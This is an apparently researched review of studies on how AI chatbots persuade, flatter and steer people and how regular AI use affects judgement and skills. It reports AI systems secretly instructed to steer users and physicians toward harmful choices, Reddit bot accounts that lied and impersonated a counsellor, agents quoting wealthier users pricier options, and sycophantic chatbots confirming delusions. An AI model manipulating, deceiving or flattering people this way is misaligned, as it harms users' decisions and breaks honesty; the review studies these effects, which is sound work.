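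Hidden influence can be very strong when people can't avoid receiving it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four decisions. The specialists went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A choice between two reasonable methods is much easier to influence than a political opinion, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Velez and colleagues. But the specialists encountered the agent's preference at every decision, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't exposed to its slant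 on economic policy.

Most of the gap therefore seems more likely to be due to how seldom the chatbot made its arguments, though this probably doesn't explain all of it. Even when the policy came up, the user presumably had some other question, and the chatbot could fit in only a few sentences of argument without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The open conversation was entirely about the policy. It also came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade.

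Researchers could use chat logs to settle much of this by comparing people in the stealth group who raised the policy with people in the ordinary group who also raised it. The comparison would be fair as long as the hidden instructions had not changed who raised the policy. It would show the effect of a hidden argument on people who received one, and the number of times each person raised the policy would measure their dose.

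### When people come back every week

A better test of accumulation would bring people back to the same subject repeatedly. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected such data from 770 Italian adults, who each had four conversations spaced a week apart. Each participant kept the same AI model throughout and discussed a single topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and the model had instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, so participants received nearly all of the intended dose.

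After each session, participants reported on a scale of up to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion. This is a weak measure of build-up because it records the amount of change but not its direction. Someone who reports a change of 20 every week may have moved 80 points one way, or 20 points back and forth. People are also poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them. The study doesn't describe a comparison group that had no conversations, so a trend over the four weeks could also come from the news or from growing used to the questionnaire. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who found the chatbot irritating or unconvincing may well have been the first to leave.

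The data are more useful for checking the model's assumption that each conversation has the same effect, d. If people report less change each week, d is probably falling, and the ceiling is lower than the simple formula gives.

Researchers have already used a stronger design to study personal advice. One study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or no chatbot. The chatbot groups had twelve sessions over three weeks, and every week the researchers asked participants whether they preferred AI or people for advice. A persuasion experiment with the same design could show whether the gap between the groups widens, levels off or closes.

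The effects could build up faster if the chatbot also learns from the people it influences. Glickman and Sharot tested such a feedback loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this bias. New participants who worked with the system became more biased over successive rounds, and more so than people who worked with another person.

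The model can also include feedback, where the chatbot repeats the person's new belief back to them, so each conversation shifts the belief by d plus a fraction g of the shift so far. The ceiling then becomes d/(1 − r − g). With r at 0.4, a g of 0.3 would double the ceiling. If r and g added up to 1 or more, there would be no ceiling, and the belief would keep moving until it reached the end of the scale.

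Glickman and Sharot's experiments support the idea that g can be above zero, but they are weak evidence about build-up over weeks. The rounds followed one another within a session, so the bias had little time to fade. People also have less reason to resist a suggestion about a stranger's face than one about how to vote.

Writing assistants are another way to deliver many small doses. An assistant that suggests words as someone types can favour one side of an issue, so the user ends up writing the argument themselves. Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. By contrast, warnings about persuasive chatbots roughly halved the effect. The difference may be that people who are busy writing pay less attention to where a phrase came from. Attitudes that shift during a writing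 task may shift back afterwards, so a test of accumulation would need to follow people who use the same biased assistant for months.

### From paid surveys to real campaigns

Researchers disagree about how much AI persuasion matters outside experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and argues that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". Cost estimates give this view some support. Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the expense of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, quotes these figures but doubts that persuasive chatbots will make as much difference as some expect, arguing that being persuasive is easy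 compared with getting someone's attention.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the laboratory results do not carry over to the real world. Much of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but the Republicans lost heavily. Polls had also underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by AI should have helped the Republicans. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a substantial audience.

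The election result is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI is not a chatbot, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without those advertisements. The reply rate from one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters is much more informative. Only 1.7% of the people it contacted replied. Some campaigns may not have been trying to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to change their minds.

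If a share p of people receive each round of persuasion, the average ceiling in the accumulation model is p × d/(1 − r). With p set to the 1.7% reply rate, monthly contact and the generous assumption that every reply leads to a full conversation worth 12.9 points, the ceiling is less than 0.4 points across everyone the campaign texts. This average is the same whether the same few people reply every month or different people do. But if the same people reply each time, they could each move by 20 points or more while everyone else stays put.

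The best counterexample is an experiment on Reddit, described by Linch, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts did better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The people they argued with were not paid survey participants and did not know they were in an experiment. But everyone who posts an opinion there has asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional.

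The two sides disagree less than it seems, because people in laboratory experiments always receive the message, while the people a campaign tries to reach often do not. The experiment by Velez and colleagues included both situations. Its open conversation moved people by 21 percentage points, about as much as AI models moved opinion on immigration in survey experiments by Chen's team. So a large effect can appear even among people who have been using a chatbot for weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have such a conversation.

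That argument is strongest for subjects people rarely discuss with a chatbot, such as a particular economic policy. It is weaker for health, money or a troubled relationship, which people bring to chatbots unprompted and may return to every week. For those subjects, p could be close to 1 among regular users, and conversations are days apart instead of months. The eight-week experiment cannot rule out a much larger build-up on those subjects.

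## Does repeated AI advice weaken people's own judgement?

Regular chatbot users may receive far more personal advice than political persuasion. Good advice improves decisions, and following it is not a sign of weak judgement. But people who get advice every day might gradually stop checking it, or lose track of what they would have decided alone.

### How researchers measure autonomy

Nobody can observe autonomy directly. Researchers instead measure behaviour that should change if it weakens, mostly in four ways:

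- Following advice, or how often people adopt what the AI suggests.
- Noticing bad advice, which includes suspecting an adviser that is working against them.
- Preferring AI to other people as a source of advice.
- Keeping one's own view, or how often people stay with their choice when the AI disagrees.

On its own, the first measure can't tell good judgement from bad. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, draws on a better standard called appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and trusting one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. A simple way to put a number on it is

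selectivity = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Suppose someone follows 60% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, so their selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points. If they later follow 90% of correct advice and still 20% of wrong advice, they rely on AI more and make better decisions. If they instead follow 90% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice, they also rely on AI more, but their selectivity has halved to 20 points. A study that counts only how often people follow advice would record more reliance in both cases.

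### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice an adviser that secretly works against them. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 under a new title. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product whose subscription eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

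One group had a neutral adviser. A second had an adviser with hidden instructions that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and none for steering them to the good one. The third group's adviser had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics. In the money decisions, people switched to the good option in 32% of cases with the neutral adviser, but in only about 5% with either of the other two advisers.

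According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the journal version reports that the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the harmful option by about five to eight. Preference for that option rose by up to 38 percentage points in decisions about money and 20 in decisions about emotions. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) overstates this result by saying that people chose badly five to eight times more often. If 20% of people would choose an option anyway, multiplying the odds by five to eight raises that share to between 56% and 67%, which is roughly three times as many people.

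The list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect, perhaps because GPT-4o already used similar tactics without being given the list. The list may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. In the money decisions, 29% of people whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called the adviser helpful.

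Expertise seems to offer little protection. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised patients in neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one towards harmful ones. The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set to 49% under the second, or about one additional harmful decision for every two the AI targeted. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model and only two suspected systematic steering.

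These effects are large, but they do not show that using AI had weakened anyone's judgement. The physicians were equally expert under both sets of instructions, and neither team varied how much AI advice people had received beforehand. Sabour and colleagues found slightly more harmful shifts in later emotional decisions than in earlier ones, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and three decisions are too few to say much about repeated use.

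The experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues is a cleaner test of whether people keep their own view, because both options at each decision were defensible. The AI agent's preference made specialists 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. The agent's preferences at the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final policy recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Yet more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

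An AI can slant its advice without being told to. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents access to users' personal information and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of them systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made the same request. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. The experiments did not test whether people would have accepted the agents' choices.

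### Do people learn from bad advice?

If bad advice put people off the way food that makes them ill does, they would rely less on a poor adviser the longer they used it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

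| Students' view of the fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Followed an assistant that had always been right | Followed an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback did become more careful. Over the first four conversations in the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant's success rate when it disagreed with the student fell from 56% to 35%, while the always-right assistant's rose from 80% to 95%. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance.)

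The correction was also incomplete. Unsure students who had just seen the assistant get four questions wrong still adopted its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance given how unsure they were. They knew it was often wrong but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

People's own knowledge provided some protection. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, students who started out confident and disagreed with it accepted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones, a selectivity of 27 points. On the questions they were least sure about, they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. This is a problem because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure.

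The experiments involved students, puzzles and conversations of about a minute. Months of use might give people clues that five conversations do not, but everyday feedback is usually slower and less clear than feedback in the laboratory. Someone whose job application fails after they followed a chatbot's advice can't easily tell whether the advice was the cause.

Reliance on AI advice should fall with the number of errors people notice, not the number they receive. Suppose someone asks for advice 100 times a year from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time. If they discover one error in five, they notice two a year. If a better assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and its mistakes are subtle enough that the person discovers only one in ten, they would notice one every five years. They would have better reason to trust the second assistant on average, but little practice at spotting its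 remaining errors.

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can also lead people to trust it too little. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even when its forecasts were better than the alternative. It also covers studies in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement, so experience doesn't reliably bring people to the right level of trust.

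Another possible remedy, which doesn't depend on feedback, is for people to form a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the experiment with trainee teachers, this made participants less susceptible to misleading advice. It gives people something to compare the advice with, but makes asking the AI less convenient.

### When an AI predicts the choice

An AI system can influence a decision without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could take either both of two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% to 45% of people took only the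 second box, compared with 15% to 26% when they believed a random device had filled it.

In the last of the four studies, 201 people made this choice five times and saw the result after each round. The predictions were not real. For some participants, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty and anyone who took it alone earned nothing. The share who took it alone fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the last one. That is about double the 15% in the random condition, but the 15% comes from a separate study in which people chose only once.

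The AI always predicted that the other participants would take only the second box, and the share who did so didn't fall. People who made that choice received $3 each time and saw the prediction come true, so their experience gave them no reason to try taking both. Feedback seems to have corrected people mainly when the cost of their choice was obvious.

The study is weaker evidence of lost judgement than it may seem. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether taking only one box is a mistake, since someone who thinks the predictor is accurate has a reason to do it. The effect is also not specific to AI. In hypothetical versions of the choice, 37% of people gave up the sure gain when a human expert had made the prediction, compared with 27% when an AI had and 11% when there was no prediction.

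### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a better test of repeated advice, because participants came back twelve times. The trial used sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, and the sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns. The topics were situations where the person's plan might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery could cause harm.

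In the weekly ratings, participants still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted through all three weeks. It should have kept growing if the effect built up with each session, so the effect seems to level off within the first few conversations.

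People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference of 0.20 SD is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. This is an average difference over the trial, so it doesn't show that each session lowered satisfaction further. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with others.

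The finding that human interaction feels more effortful comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which 592 people had one conversation each. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort (0.18 SD) to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough.

Of the measures taken after every session, only feeling understood by the chatbot rose over the three weeks. It rose with both the sycophantic and the neutral versions, but faster with the sycophantic one, even though neither had access to earlier conversations. Certainty and mood stayed flat or fell slightly. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, is probably the closest thing to judgement that the researchers measured, and they found no effect on it.

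The trial is mainly evidence about strength, since it mostly compares two chatbots that people used equally often. It can't show how preferences would have changed without AI, because the group with no chatbot completed only the first and last surveys.

### When more reliance is justified

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and measured their reliance on it after every session. Willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 SD per session, or roughly 0.3 SD from the first day to the last. People also rated the model as more competent and more useful each day, as one would expect if they were discovering that its advice was good.

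The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues trusted bad advice too, so a rise in perceived competence is not enough to justify more reliance. Akbulut and colleagues tested for overreliance by giving people the chance to accept impossible suggestions from the AI. They ran this test only once, after the last session, so it can't show whether people had become less selective. Everyone in the study also used AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from that of answering the same questions every day.

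More worryingly, after five days participants in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In one of these groups the model had no prior information about participants, and in the other it had access to earlier conversations. In the third group, where the model had information from a survey participants had filled in, comfort with asking friends and experts did not fall. The decline may therefore depend on how the model behaves as well as on how often people use it.

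Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. According to the paper's title, following the advice does not improve people's well-being. This doesn't show that their judgement weakened, since plenty of sensible advice makes no difference to how people feel.

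*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI advice can counteract people's biases. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, advice from a measurably sycophantic model still moved people away from their initial leanings on average. More sycophancy weakened the effect, but the information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery. If autonomy were measured only by how often people kept their own view, this shift would count as a loss, even if they had simply learned something relevant. The effect was larger among people who used AI more often, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if regular use mainly entrenched people's views. However, participants chose how much they used AI, so the comparison doesn't show that regular use caused the difference.

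*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports another experiment, in which people initially preferred the AI's advice in 27% of ethical dilemmas. This rose to 47% once they had evidence that the advice was high quality.

Justified reliance alone could therefore explain the results from the ethical dilemmas and the UK trial, as well as the rising willingness in *Tailored to you*. None of these results shows that people became worse at rejecting bad advice. People did accept bad advice in the hidden-aim experiments, but those experiments don't show that earlier use of AI made them more likely to. To test whether it does, researchers could randomly assign people to months of AI advice or none, and then measure how well each group distinguishes good advice from bad when it comes from a new adviser.

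### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Usage data can show how often problems occur outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They define someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. Deferring to an adviser or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself.

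A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated that potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. The team found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

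These ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but many could still be one level off, which matters on a scale with only four levels. The team thinks its figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for software work could therefore face little of this risk.

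Counting conversations also doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe distortion of beliefs were equally likely in every conversation, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. The cases are probably concentrated among far fewer people, because the potential for disempowerment was higher in conversations where users seemed vulnerable, attached to the AI or dependent on it.

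There are hints of a dose effect within conversations. In most of the patterns of belief distortion that Sharma and colleagues identified, the problem escalated as the conversation went on, often as the user built on each confirmation. But a growing delusion may also make people talk for longer.

The trend over time comes from a separate dataset of conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. The timing matched the release of new Claude models, but the team doesn't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters. The data also can't show whether individual users became more dependent the longer they used Claude.

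Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers partly train models on people's preferences, so such ratings could reward the behaviour. The sycophancy trial's researchers let 500 people try all three versions of the chatbot, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best. Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophancy, but they were making set decisions in an experiment. The other group was discussing personal situations, where people may want sympathy as much as advice.

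## Does regular use of AI weaken skills?

People often do better work with AI than without it, but good assisted work is weak evidence of what they could do alone. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) states this principle as "assisted performance is not retained competence". To find out whether AI has weakened a skill, researchers take the AI away and compare people who had been using it with people who never had it.

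The comparison group matters because people normally get better at a task by practising it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 American graduates arrange objects in logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could ask a simulated AI for help. By the end, people who could easily get this help were placing 1.32 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, while people with no AI had improved by 1.95. Without that comparison, the AI might seem to have done no harm.

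### Losing a skill and never learning it

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an existing skill through long disuse while AI does the work. A student who uses AI from the start may never learn the skill. An expert who has lost a skill can probably recover it by practising without AI again, but the student would have to learn it for the first time.

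Losing a skill and failing to learn one need different tests. Researchers can compare experts with their own earlier performance, ideally alongside colleagues who had no AI over the same months. Learners have no earlier performance to measure against, so researchers have to compare them with other learners. Most of the experiments are about learning, probably because a failure to learn a new skill can appear within an hour, whereas a skill built up over years may take months to fade.

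### Learning with AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly varied what each class could use during practice:

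- Some classes had only their notes and textbook.
- Some had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, much like ChatGPT.
- Some had a GPT-4 tutor that knew the solutions and had instructions to give hints instead of answers.

The plain version raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exams were hard and scores were low, so the 17% drop was only 5.4 points out of 100. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as with no AI.

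Bastani and colleagues conclude that students learned less mainly because they used GPT-4 as a crutch, rather than because of its mistakes. GPT-4 gave the right answer only about half the time, but its errors of logic, which were the most common kind, lowered practice scores a lot and made little difference to the exam. Students with the plain version did not think they had learned less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers, most of them experienced. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, and a random half could ask GPT-4o for help. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group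 without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned some people to use GPT-5 for most of a 13- to 15-minute session, then removed it without warning. Everyone then had three more problems to solve and could skip any of them.

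| Experiment | Solved with no AI earlier | Solved after using AI | Skipped with no AI earlier | Skipped after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions because it tested people before the AI was available. The first excluded people who got too few of the early problems right, but weak students in the AI group could use the AI to solve them, so more weak students remained in that group. In the second experiment, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, not because they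 had become less able. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Two other studies suggest that some effects last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Immediately afterwards, 24% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, rising to 41% at a later test. The figure for the other group was 4% both times. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework did worse afterwards, and the difference lasted.

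Not every experiment found harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, people who had used AI did no worse once it was gone, and those with less education did slightly better. This is fairly weak evidence about learning, because the follow-up came immediately and did not test the same skills on a new task, so people may have remembered what the AI had told them.

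### Asking for answers or for explanations

The conflicting results make more sense if the effect depends on what people ask the AI to do. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers in the AI group and sorted them by how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
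| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The time people took does not explain their scores. Those who asked the AI only about concepts took as long as those who gradually handed the work over to it, but scored 30 points higher. The first and fourth groups both let the AI write their code and differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it.

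With two to seven people in each group, the exact scores mean little. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or able ones may have asked for explanations and would have done well anyway. The second fractions experiment shows how large this problem can be. Among people with access to AI, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who reported not using it at all solved 89%. The group that never had access solved 77%. Neither of the last two groups used AI, so the 12-point gap between them must come from something else, such as motivation.

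The school experiment is better evidence because Bastani and colleagues assigned classes to an AI that gave answers or a tutor that gave hints. Both groups had AI for the same sessions, but only the group given answers, which used plain GPT-4, did worse on the exam. The tutor also had the correct solutions, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of hints. Still, it shows that equal time with AI can have quite different effects on learning.

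### When experts already have the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

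After the clinics introduced the AI system, the date of the examination determined whether it was switched on. This made the comparison between colonoscopies with and without AI fair, but the comparison between the periods before and after the introduction was not randomised. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that this extra workload may have caused the decline. The patients in the two periods also differed, but the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with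 a real loss of skill.

Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the system was introduced. The AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill. Alternatively, the busier clinics and different patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI, or the difference may be due to chance.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with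 AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did no better afterwards than before, so the AI had neither weakened their skill nor lastingly improved it.

The Norwegian doctors did an average of 134 colonoscopies with AI, compared with about 39 in the Polish data, but the larger dose had no visible effect. The trial could have detected a large effect. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian trial had no group of doctors who never used AI.

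Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors who are used to AI become less watchful when it is off, the effect could disappear soon after they stop using it. The Polish result, if it is real, would then reflect a temporary lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. The team also cites a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline even though the doctors kept using AI in other colonoscopies. That study counts against both a gradual loss of skill and a lasting lapse in attention, although the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which would have hidden a decline.

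AI may even help people learn a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Evidence from other professions is similarly mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the comparison group on a later task done without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI and others had let it do their work. Yao also cites a study of call-centre workers, who handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant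 than they had before they first used it.

### Is there an amount at which the loss begins?

No study has found a dose-response relationship between AI use and skill loss. The experiments by Bastani, Shen and Liu and their colleagues each assigned participants to AI or no AI, rather than to different amounts of use. The colonoscopy studies compared periods with and without AI, and how many AI-assisted procedures each doctor did depended on their workload.

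Wu and colleagues came closest to assigning several doses. Their participants earned points for solving puzzles and lost some each time they asked for help, which revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly made this penalty small or large, or made help unavailable.

| Condition | Average number of requests | Improvement (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.95 |
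| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The three results lie almost on a straight line, with each request associated with about 0.1 less improvement. They show no sign that the first few requests are harmless, but a curve with a threshold could also fit them, and even the difference between cheap help and no AI could easily be chance (one-sided p < 0.10). The number of requests also varied widely within each condition, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

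The number of requests for help may also be the wrong measure of dose. When Wu and colleagues accounted for people's initial ability and how long they worked on each puzzle before asking for help, the time spent working alone predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests no longer did. People chose how long to try, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the results from the school and the programmers.

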